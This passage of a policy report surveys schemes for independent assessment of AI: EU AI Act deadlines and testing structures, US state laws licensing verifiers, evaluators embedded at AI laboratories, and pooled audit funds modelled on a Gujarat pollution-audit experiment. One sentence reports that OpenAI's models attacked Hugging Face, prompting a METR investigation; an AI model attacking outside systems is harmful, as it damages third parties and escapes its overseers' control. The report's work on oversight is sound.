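| Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| At least one national sandbox in each country | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2027 |
| Compliance of older systems meant for public authorities | August 2, 2030 | Unchanged |

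A reasonable argument for the delay was that a developer assessing its own product without agreed standards must guess what counts as accurate enough, and a council can't easily compare two developers who guessed differently. But the delay also gives developers more time to sell systems that nobody has checked. A developer that lawfully sells one copy before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly.

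A company that starts selling a benefits tool to councils in November 2027 could sell the same version to another council in 2029 without having assessed it under the Act. The tool would have to comply by August 2030 because public authorities use it, but a private employer's recruitment software has no such deadline. The rule may also discourage developers from improving their systems, since a major redesign would make the full duties apply.

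### A shared laboratory for national authorities

National authorities will have to judge whether developers assessed their products properly, and many will lack the staff to do it. Under Article 84 of the Act, the Commission must designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures" as a shared service for these authorities (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 84*). The article has applied since August 2, 2026, but sets no deadline for the designation.

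The structures' tasks come from an older law on product safety, under which shared EU facilities test products at the request of national authorities, advise them and develop new test methods. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 152*, from the Act's preamble, says the aim is to reinforce the member states' capacity. Countries can save money by pooling testers, much as hospitals can. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the 27 member countries hired ten AI testers at €100,000 a year each, for a total of €27 million a year. A shared team of 60 would cost €6 million and could include specialists in speech, medical images and benefits decisions, for whom a small country would not have enough work.

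However, a council cannot order a test from such a laboratory. It would have to complain to its national authority, which would decide whether the case warranted a test. The laboratory would then examine whether the system broke the law, not whether it suited the council. For the tests to help buyers, the authorities would at least have to publish the results.

### Test sites for developers

Europe also has public test sites that are already running. In 2023 the EU and its member countries began co-funding four networks of testing and experimentation facilities, with a combined budget of about €220 million over five years. TEF-Health covers medical AI, and the other three cover farming, manufacturing and cities. A company can try a weeding robot in a real field, for example, or test traffic software in a city that has agreed to take part.

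Any European developer with a product close to market can apply, though the facilities mainly aim to help small companies. Prices depend on the test, and public subsidies allow discounts, usually largest for small firms. Of all Europe's schemes, these come closest to a shared public testing service, with public money, physical sites and experts from many countries. But their customers, like TEF-Health's, are developers, so the number of companies served would not show how many buyers learned anything from the results.

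The choice of sectors also leaves out much of what public institutions buy. The network for cities, CitCom.ai, covers energy, transport and local services such as water and waste. None of the four networks specializes in schools, courts or benefits, where the main danger is an unfair decision and a physical test site would help little. Unless the EU and its member states extend it, the networks' five-year funding runs out around the end of 2027, just as the duties for Annex III systems begin.

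With modest changes, the facilities could also serve buyers. For example, ten cities that wanted a tool for sorting housing applications could ask CitCom.ai to test three products on the same past cases and publish the results. The cities would need a budget for the tests and a way to make suppliers take part, such as refusing to consider any product that hadn't been tested.

National sandboxes will have a similar limitation. The July regulation gives small companies, but not public buyers, priority in a sandbox that the AI Office may set up. Councils can, however, join real-world trials, because the Act lets a developer run one in partnership with an institution that may later use the system. A council could take part on condition that it receives the full results.

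### Buying a system before the rules apply

Until December 2027, a school or council has to rely mainly on older laws and its own contracts. The Act already bans some uses, including software that claims to read pupils' emotions from their faces, except for medical or safety reasons. Data protection law requires a council to assess the risks before it uses people's records in ways likely to endanger their rights. Neither the bans nor data protection law requires an independent test of whether a system works.

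Since July 2026, deployers have been able to check for bias using sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, when no other data would do. They must protect the data, delete it afterwards and keep it from other parties, so a council could not send such records to a shared laboratory. The laboratory could instead send its test to the council, as in the sepsis study of four American health systems.

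From December 2027, public bodies and some others will have to assess how a high-risk system might affect people's rights before they start using it. The AI Office has published a draft template for this assessment and is taking comments until January 15, 2027, according to Uuk. The template will save councils from designing their own, but they will still need evidence from the supplier to fill it in.

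Institutions also need to watch how their staff use general chatbots. From December 2027, a council that turns one into a tool for judging benefit claims can become the legal provider of a high-risk system, with all of a developer's duties. The chatbot's maker would normally have to share documentation, known weaknesses and access for testing, but it can avoid this by clearly stating that customers must not use its product for high-risk purposes. Many companies will probably add this to their terms.

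For now, the most practical protection for these institutions is the purchase contract. In 2025 a network of public buyers, with the Commission's support, published model clauses for purchasing AI. A council can use them to demand technical documentation, accuracy figures and a right to audit before the law requires them. A small school still has little bargaining power, but a regional education authority buying for 300 schools could make the clauses a condition of purchase and hire one tester for all the schools.

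## Private verifiers licensed by government

A government that cannot hire enough testers can supervise private ones instead. This is the main alternative to a public testing body. Officials approve independent verification organizations (IVOs), which assess the AI systems. California and Connecticut passed laws in 2026 to approve IVOs, but neither state requires developers or deployers to use one. Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028, but the state will not approve the auditors. Under two proposals in Congress, the government would approve auditors and require developers to use them.

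### Four state laws

| Law | Who must undergo assessment | Who approves assessors | Independence | Reward or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Government Operations Agency | No control by the assessed party, and no fee that depends on the result | Courts can take an audit into account |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Nobody, but auditors must register from 2029 | No conflicting interests, and no auditing of one's own work | Auditors who break the rules can lose their registration |
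| Connecticut HB 5222 | Nobody | Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five IVOs | Must be a third party with a policy on conflicts of interest | Developers can use verification as evidence in some lawsuits |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | Nobody | Neither side has a financial interest in the other, and no fee that depends on the result | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

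California's governor signed both of the state's laws on September 9, 2026. The final text of the first, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the Government Operations Agency to publish its criteria for IVOs by January 1, 2028. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates. It must report its methods and any relevant funding changes to the agency and the legislature each year. It does not have to publish its findings on any product, so a council would get a list of credible assessors but not their assessments.

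Developers gain little from an audit that meets the state's standards. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. The 2025 version of the bill offered what the law firm Pillsbury called a "certification shield", a legal defence against some claims for developers whose systems an approved body had certified. The bill's sponsor, a group called Fathom, hoped to become a certifying body, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)*. The state's chamber of commerce and its association of consumer lawyers opposed the bill. Without the shield, a lenient certificate cannot by itself defeat an injured person's claim, but developers have less reason to pay for an assessment.

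The second law regulates the auditors. From January 1, 2029, they must register before selling or carrying out audits of the AI controls a company needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). They must describe their methods and pay a fee, but they do not have to pass a test of competence. They cannot assign an employee to an audit if that person was responsible for the system at the client within the previous 12 months. An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after an audit. The final law bars this only during the audit, which is a weakness because testers and laboratory staff already overlap.

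An auditor's report must list what the auditor did not assess and the evidence it could not get. This list would be useful to a buyer, but the auditor has to give the report only to the company it audited.

Even a register of auditors costs money to run. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) gives the agency's estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the scheme. The upper figure is about what the federal testing centre spends in total. If 100 auditors registered, each would have to pay $50,000 a year to cover $5 million, which could keep out small specialist firms.

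Connecticut's pilot began as a section of SB 5, and HB 5222 replaced that section with a similar one, according to a bill analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). The enacted version, section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), takes effect on October 1, 2027, and the pilot ends on March 31, 2031.

In a statement published by Fathom, Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, describes an approach in which government sets the safety outcomes and licensed experts verify them. In Connecticut, however, each IVO proposes which harms it will check for, how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it, and the department decides whether to approve the IVO. This lets specialists write standards that officials could not, but it also lets an IVO propose an easy target that would attract customers. The department's main defence is its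 power to drop an IVO if a verified model causes a harm the IVO was supposed to check for and the harm reveals a serious flaw in the IVO's methods.

The pilot could suit deployers better than the other laws do. It covers injury, property damage, privacy and "other harms", and an IVO must have a procedure for reassessing a model after a major change, including a change in where or how people use it, so an IVO could specialize in benefits software. But developers can use verification as evidence only when private parties sue over personal injury or property damage. A wrongly refused benefit probably counts as neither, so the supplier of a system like Michigan's MiDAS would gain little from taking part. The state must also evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it begins, when there may be few verified models to study.

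Illinois, unlike California and New York, requires an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this requirement to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier safety and can see unredacted documents, but the developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials are entitled only to the redacted version.

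The auditor checks whether the developer obeyed the law, which includes following a safety framework that the developer wrote for itself. A company with vague commitments could therefore pass more easily than one with demanding ones. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls and can recommend improvements, but the company does not have to adopt them. The auditor does not have to test any models. For the smallest developer covered, the maximum fine for a first missed audit would be about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

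Elsewhere, Virginia has ordered a study of IVOs, and an Ohio bill would offer them a voluntary license.

### Proposals in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4, 2026. Under the draft, the director of the federal testing centre would license IVOs, and large frontier developers would have to hire one, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reports a revenue threshold of $500 million, the same as in Illinois. Kalkar and colleagues add that audits would happen twice a year, that the act would override some state AI laws, and that people could sue an IVO only for willful misconduct.

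That immunity would make it easier to start an IVO, since a single lawsuit after a disaster could bankrupt a small firm. It would also remove a reason to be careful. Investors can sue an accounting firm that negligently misses a fraud, but an IVO that carelessly approved a dangerous model would mainly risk losing its license, and the centre that could revoke it has little money and no permanent leader.

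The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would also require an assessment every six months by IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department. A developer that releases a model every two months would release about three between assessments. Unless the IVO also worked between the scheduled dates, it would sometimes assess a model months after customers had started using it.

Neither proposal is likely to become law. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that many observers do not expect the House draft to leave committee. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) says that the White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. The FRONTIER AI Act will lapse in January if Congress has not passed it.

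### A self-regulator for AI companies

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private nonprofit that supervises more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join and pay fees. FINRA inspects its members and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees FINRA and approves most of its rules.

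A body like FINRA for AI could pay more than the civil service. It would examine every developer itself, so no company could look for a more lenient verifier. But FINRA's authority comes from federal law, and thousands of firms share its costs. A frontier AI body might depend on half a dozen companies for nearly all its income, and those companies would also employ most of the people qualified to write its rules. The risk of capture would be high unless a government agency had the expertise to overrule the body.

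Kalkar and colleagues write that the Trump administration and the leading laboratories have endorsed a form of self-regulation under a "voluntary accord", and that developers currently choose and pay their own evaluators. Such an accord lacks FINRA's most important power, which is to shut out a firm that refuses to cooperate.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some outside assessors already work inside the laboratories. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of the nonprofit METR access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners stationed in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

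OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These assessors may notice things that a tester with two weeks of remote access would miss, such as a safety concern that managers overruled. But they are only partly like bank examiners, who work for a regulator and have a legal right to be there. METR works inside both companies by agreement, and if Anthropic ended its arrangement, no law would require the company to let METR back in. Illinois's law will require Anthropic to hire an auditor, but the company could choose one other than METR.

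Kalkar and colleagues worry that embedding evaluators with developers makes it seem normal for developers to set the terms of evaluation. They point to early disputes over publication and to the limited time evaluators get. Evaluators and laboratory staff often move in the same professional circles and hold similar views about which risks matter, so evaluators may overlook the same problems as the people they assess. Anthropic has worked with the consulting company Accenture to create an evaluation business. If Anthropic had a financial interest in that business, it could not hire the business for the Illinois audit.

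"Independent assessment" can mean a short remote test or a permanent presence at the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by the auditing institute AVERI and co-authors, proposed four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish such assessments. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and with limited inside information, roughly as leading outside testers already did. Higher levels require deeper access to the company and stronger evidence. At level 4, auditors verify continuously, using methods meant to work even if the developer tries to deceive them, which would give rival governments enough confidence to rely on the results in a treaty.

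A law could use the levels to require a certain depth of audit, though Illinois's law does this only loosely. METR's access at Anthropic probably allows work above level 1, but Anthropic can end the arrangement, so it falls well short of level 4. The levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the system is. A system could do badly in a very thorough audit, so a buyer should not read "level 3" as a good mark.

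### Which audits suit private firms

Supporters of private verifiers expect them to pay better, start sooner and improve through competition. The argument about pay is strong, because civil service salaries lag far behind the industry's. A private firm can also set up a team for hospital software without waiting for a ministry to approve the posts. But licensing does not create more testers, and private verifiers would recruit from the same small pool as the public laboratories. Competition also improves testing only if customers want rigorous tests, and a developer that picks its own verifier may prefer an easy one.

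In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) examined who designs the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it in nine other auditing regimes. These include aircraft certification, radio devices, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, company accounts and medical software. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government checks only the auditors.

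Stein and colleagues explain these differences mainly by how critical the audit is. Public bodies do more of the work when outsiders could suffer severe harm, the risks are uncertain, the information is sensitive, or a company's claims are expensive to verify. They also do more in industries with only a few large companies. When an audit is less critical, efficiency matters more, and the work can go to whoever has the staff, skills and access or can acquire them fastest.

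Stein and colleagues propose a three-step method for deciding who should audit AI. A government first judges how critical each part of an audit is, then asks who could do it efficiently, and finally chooses the auditor. They conclude that public bodies should take part directly in safety-critical tests of advanced models, especially tests that require access to a model's inner workings. Government-appointed auditors could share this work. Private firms under public oversight could check a developer's management and security, and run tests that need only the model's answers. A jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees to do the government's share.

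The study shows how governments have divided the work, but not which division catches the most faults. Aviation is an awkward precedent because the American regulator lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the certification work. Congressional investigators criticized that practice after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. The method is still a sensible starting point, because a private firm's mistake about a dangerous AI model could harm millions of people who had no say in hiring the firm.

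By this reasoning, the federal proposals give private firms too much of the most critical work, and public employees should at least share the testing that METR's staff are doing. Illinois's audit suits a private firm better because it examines how a company manages risk, but the state has no programme for checking the auditors' work.

Private verifiers look more useful for the products that councils, schools and hospitals buy. Many suppliers sell these products, in too many versions for one public laboratory to test, and testers can learn most of what they need from a system's outputs. A benefits tool can still do serious harm, so a public body should set the acceptable error rate and check a sample of the verifiers' work. However, none of the four state laws requires testing of these products.

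### The questions deployers need answered

Kalkar and colleagues object that policymakers have designed these schemes around the companies that build frontier models, while hospitals, employers and public agencies need evidence about how AI works in their own settings. Only three of the eight American laws and proposals they list would make assessment mandatory for anyone (Illinois's law and the two proposals in Congress), and all three concern catastrophic risks from frontier models.

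Illinois counts a risk as catastrophic if a frontier model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come from certain causes, such as the model helping with weapons or carrying out a cyberattack itself. Michigan's wrongful fraud accusations affected tens of thousands of people but would not have qualified.

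Licensed verifiers could reasonably start with catastrophic risks, because nobody can undo the release of a biological weapon and the few companies involved can easily afford an audit. Hospitals and councils would also benefit if developers made AI-assisted cyberattacks harder. But verifiers who gain their experience at a few frontier laboratories will have little practice in testing benefits software, and governments may find it hard to redirect the profession later.

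Kalkar and some of her coauthors belong to organizations that evaluate AI and could gain from a wider market, just as Fathom could have gained from California's original bill. The texts of the laws support their objection regardless of these interests.

Under the proposal, lawmakers would decide which systems need assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO) according to how people use them. A model that screens job applicants might need it, while the same model used to draft emails would not. Each license would cover a particular kind of work, so an IVO approved to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms could not automatically test a model's cyber abilities. An IVO could not sell advice on fixing the faults it found. The oversight body would re-examine some assessments chosen at random, along with the most consequential ones and any that drew credible complaints.

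Every assessment would also produce a short public statement of the overall result, its limitations, and the version and uses it covered. A school could use this to rule out an AI tutor that had failed or had been tested only on adults. If there were no reliable way to test something, the IVO would have to disclose that.

This last rule may often matter. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. A government license shows that an assessor is qualified, but does not make an unproven test reliable.

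In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the centre, an American digital rights group, says an assessment scheme should examine the most consequential causes of risk, cover the harms that affect people most, and protect the public more than it protects AI companies. The group says the scope of a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. The law puts the duty on deployers, as Kalkar and colleagues might wish, but it applies only to tools that play a large part in the hiring decision, and employers make the first judgement about whether theirs do.

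Public buyers could use private verifiers without waiting for a law to require it. Once California has designated its first IVOs, a county there could refuse to buy a benefits tool unless an IVO had tested it for that use, and could require the supplier to hand over the full report. If the test cost $200,000 and the supplier spread the whole cost across 100 such customers, each contract would rise by $2,000. Suppliers would be more likely to agree if the demand came from the state's purchasing office or from many counties buying together.

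## Funds that assign and pay the auditors

Even when a county requires an audit by a licensed verifier, the supplier usually chooses and pays the verifier. The supplier can ask several firms how they would run the test, then hire the one most likely to pass its product, a practice called auditor shopping. Strict auditors lose work this way even if no client asks them to falsify anything. A pooled fund would prevent auditor shopping by choosing each company's auditor.

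Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis are the usual warning against letting companies choose and pay their own auditors. Banks bundled home loans, many of them to borrowers likely to default, and sold shares in the bundles to investors. They paid rating agencies to grade each bundle. Kalkar and colleagues recount that a bank that did not get the top grade from one agency went to another. Investors relied on the grades and lost heavily when the housing market collapsed.

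*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research suggesting that the agencies could have done better. At one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged such bundles more accurately than the more commercially minded team that issued them. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign an agency to each new bundle. The final law left the decision to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which never set up such a system.

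AI evaluators can also depend on the companies they investigate. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that OpenAI paid for the credits METR used to investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The investigation used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for. An investigator that depends on a company's credits may have to stop if the company stops supplying them, although OpenAI's payment is not evidence of bias.

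### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on assigning and paying auditors centrally comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. After farmers there went to court in 1995 over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, the High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to hire outside auditors. An auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

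The rules barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certificate. But plants could still buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, while proper measurements at a textile plant cost about $800. Some auditors had evidently not taken all the readings they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to study all 473 plants subject to these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat. Most were textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

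In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat $900 per plant, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning the auditor or the plant. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received $1,050 per plant and the least accurate quarter received $700.

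Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at plants that still hired their own auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for soot and dust, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

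Under the new system that share was about 5%, roughly 80% lower. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the pool paid them. The improvement therefore came from the terms the auditors worked under, not just from better auditors joining the scheme.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.41). A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports the reduction as 28%. Most of it was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The 0.21 estimate depends heavily on a few very dirty plants. It fell to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of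 readings, though they had reason to think those readings were genuine.

The dirtiest plants cut pollution the most, probably because they were the most likely to be punished. When the board found pollution above ten times the limit, it warned the plant of closure or cut off its power more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for small violations. More honest audits would probably have changed little if the board had ignored them.

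### From chimneys to AI systems

Nobody knows how much of the improvement came from pooled payment alone. Every plant in the new system got random assignment, fixed fees and repeat measurements together, and the sample was too small to test each part separately. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but all the assigned auditors started on them at the same time.

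Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the scheme depend on one another. An auditor could keep the higher fee and go on inventing readings if nobody repeated the measurements. If firms still chose their own auditors, a reputation for leniency would continue to attract customers.

Gujarat adopted only part of the tested system. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors at random, and plants have paid a fixed price. But the board had not introduced on-site repeat measurements by 2019, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). 3ie, which funded the study, suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain this. The experiment does not show how well this partial version works. Two other Indian states consulted on similar rules but did not adopt them.

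The repeat measurements would be the hardest part for an AI fund to copy. In Gujarat, auditors and colleges used the same methods at the same outlets, and the law set a limit for each pollutant. Two testers checking whether a chatbot gives safe medical advice may ask different questions and disagree about which answers are safe. The developer may also update the model between their tests. If the fund paid testers a bonus for agreeing, it might reward them for making the same mistakes.

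Narrow systems are more like chimneys, because a second tester can more easily repeat the first one's measurements. A fund could give a second tester the same version of a fraud detector and the same 1,000 past cases, and check whether both testers counted the same number of false accusations. The fund would still need investigators to establish which accusations were false. For general-purpose models, a second tester could at least check that the first had run the tests it described and reported all the results.

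The supply of auditors also differs. The Gujarat experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second. If only six AI evaluators could test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and three had recently worked for its developer, excluding those three would leave only three to choose from at random. Learning how a company works also takes time, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors to complex work for more than a year at a time.

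They also acknowledge the counterargument that auditors in a market with few firms have valuable reputations to protect, even when clients pay them. They reply that recent American history shows concern for reputation is not enough without regulatory oversight.

### Three plans for AI audits

The earliest of three plans for an AI fund is voluntary. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading developers pay into an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the first members together and provide the initial money. Each company might then contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at the time.

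An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. It would rotate assessors after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference. Contributions would be based on capital spending, so they would grow with the industry, and a company that spent $200 billion would owe $100 million. But this is an awkward way to share the cost, because a developer that rents its computers has much lower capital spending than one that builds data centres.

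The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) proposed a federal body to do a similar job. The clearinghouse would first accredit audit firms against minimum standards. Developers that opted in would pay fees, and the clearinghouse would assign an accredited auditor to each audit. It would also oversee the auditors and help new firms enter the market.

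Developers in the scheme could no longer choose their own auditors, but a developer that expected a bad result could stay out. Even in Gujarat, where the law required audits, about 30% of plants in both systems filed no report. Government buyers could make membership more attractive by refusing to buy from developers outside the scheme. The federation wants Congress to act partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened independent agencies. The same decisions could expose a federal clearinghouse to White House pressure over which auditor it assigns.

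Kalkar and colleagues propose a law requiring companies to pay in advance. A publicly accountable body would approve the fund's budget and fees, and a fund administrator would hold the money. The administrator would be part of the body that licenses IVOs but have separate governance that excludes both companies and IVOs.

When a system needed testing, IVOs would submit plans and prices to an independent committee. The committee would compare prices only among the plans that were technically good enough. A company could object to an IVO that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications, but could not pick a replacement.

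The administrator would pay the IVO as it completed agreed stages of the work, without seeing the findings, so the administrator could not reward favourable ones. For an AI tutor, the findings would go to the schools, teachers and parents as well as the developer, with confidential details removed where necessary. Of the three plans, this one does the most for deployers but needs the most new institutions.

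A regulator can get some of the same benefits without a fund. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an independent review of a financial firm, appoint the reviewer itself and make the firm pay. This works for occasional investigations where an authority already supervises the companies, but most suppliers of AI to schools and councils have no such supervisor.

### The compulsory levy in American accounting

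The United States already uses a compulsory levy to pay for checking auditors. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from the company. Koivula and Tlaie write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

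The PCAOB is a private nonprofit that registers, inspects and disciplines the auditors of public companies. Those companies and stockbrokers fund it through mandatory fees, and any that refuse to pay face legal action. The SEC approves its budget. The 2027 budget is $350m (Umesh, 2026), which is 35 times what the federal AI testing centre has.

But the levy pays only for the PCAOB's oversight. Public companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so the PCAOB is a precedent for how an AI audit fund could collect money, but not for how it could assign auditors. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly.

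An overseer like the PCAOB would still fill a gap. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" and sees a "giant loophole" in the White House's accord with AI companies. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and could gain from rules that favour accredited assessors, but the question is still fair.

Inspections of auditors need some of the secrecy that protected Gujarat's repeat measurements. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay $50 million, partly because its staff had used leaked lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. An AI fund would face the same risk of leaks, because its staff and the evaluators would often have worked together before.

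The levy means the PCAOB does not depend on Congress for money each year, but it has not removed political control. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the SEC, though the Senate dropped that part. The board's budget has also fallen, from about $400 million for 2025 to $350 million for 2027. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. Investors rely on company audits much as hospitals and councils would rely on AI audits. An AI fund could protect the interests of those institutions better by giving them seats on the committee that decides what to test.

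### A $200 million levy, worked through

Suppose a law sets a levy of $200 million a year, roughly twice the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, and divides it among five developers in proportion to their AI revenue. The revenues below are invented and total $200 billion, so each developer pays 0.1% of its AI revenue.

| Developer | Yearly AI revenue | Levy | Levy if A pays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
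| A | $80 billion | $80 million | $0 |
| B | $60 billion | $60 million | $100 million |
| C | $30 billion | $30 million | $50 million |
| D | $20 billion | $20 million | $33 million |
| E | $10 billion | $10 million | $17 million |

If the developers passed the whole levy on to customers, a school paying $50,000 a year for an AI service would pay $50 more. But the fund would depend on A for 40% of its income. If A withheld its payment while challenging the law in court, the fund would lose $80 million or have to charge the other four developers two-thirds more. The PCAOB is less vulnerable because it collects from thousands of companies. Kalkar and colleagues want the law to provide for advance payment and sufficient reserves, which would help a fund with five payers get through such a dispute.

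A levy based on revenue would also miss developers that give their models away, and a company that sells many other products could dispute how much of its revenue comes from AI. If the law did not define AI revenue carefully, courts would have to define it.

Kalkar and colleagues would divide the fund into five accounts. The amounts in this example are again invented.

| Account | What it pays for | Amount |
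|---|---|---|
| Core verification | Contracts with IVOs | $120 million |
| Protected reserve | Repeat tests and responses to incidents | $30 million |
| Shared methods and new entrants | Reusable tests, training and grants | $25 million |
| Public reporting | Publishing combined findings | $5 million |
| Administration and oversight | Assignments, security, appeals and reviews | $20 million |

A central test costs $3 million in the pooling illustration. At that price, the first account would pay for 40 tests. The protected reserve could pay to repeat eight of them, matching Gujarat's rate of 20%, and have $6 million left for incidents. Neither the companies nor the original IVO could veto a repeat test.

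If each of the five developers released a new model every two months, testing all 30 releases would cost $90 million. The remaining $30 million would pay for central tests of ten products that schools, hospitals and councils buy. If the fund also paid for local checks at 500 institutions, testing each product would cost $18 million, so the $30 million would cover only one. The law governing the fund would therefore have to reserve money for deployers' needs, or testing frontier models could use up nearly all of the fund.

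### Who could cut off the money

The four main sources of money expose a testing body to pressure from different people.

| Source | Who pays | Main advantage | Who could threaten the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | Taxpayers | It can pay for tests of any product | Ministers and legislators, in any yearly budget |
| User fees | Companies whose products the body reviews | Income can grow with the workload | Companies that submit fewer products, and legislators when the fee law expires |
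| Levy on developers | Every developer above a set size | Companies owe it whether or not anyone tests their products | The largest payers, and the authority that approves the budget |
| Charges on deployers | Hospitals, schools, councils and agencies | The payers want accurate results | The payers, when their own budgets shrink |

Tax funding suits the economics of testing best, because everyone can use a published result. It also lets a body test products from suppliers too small to pay for a test. But the American testing centre and FedRAMP show how little money a legislature may provide, and how quickly a new administration can cut staff.

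User fees from drug companies have paid for much of the growth in American drug review, in exchange for deadlines on decisions. This arrangement depends on companies needing a decision before they can sell a drug. A body that offered voluntary testing would lose customers if it raised its fees, and might lose even more if it published harsh findings.

A levy avoids this problem because a developer cannot reduce its bill by refusing tests. But a levy on frontier developers would have few payers. Five companies can easily coordinate a lobbying campaign, and the government may listen if it depends on them for military or economic reasons. The levy would also charge these developers for testing products they had no part in building, such as Michigan's MiDAS. Lawmakers could instead charge every company that sells AI to public institutions a small percentage of those sales. That would spread the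 cost more fairly and make the fund less dependent on any one payer, though collecting the money would require more staff.

If deployers were charged, the fund's money would come from institutions that want to know about faults. If 20,000 institutions shared $200 million equally, each would pay $10,000 a year. A large hospital group could easily afford that, but a village school might have to give up the AI tool or something more useful. If payment were voluntary, institutions could also wait for others to pay. Kalkar and colleagues want deployers to contribute eventually. A sliding scale could exempt the smallest.

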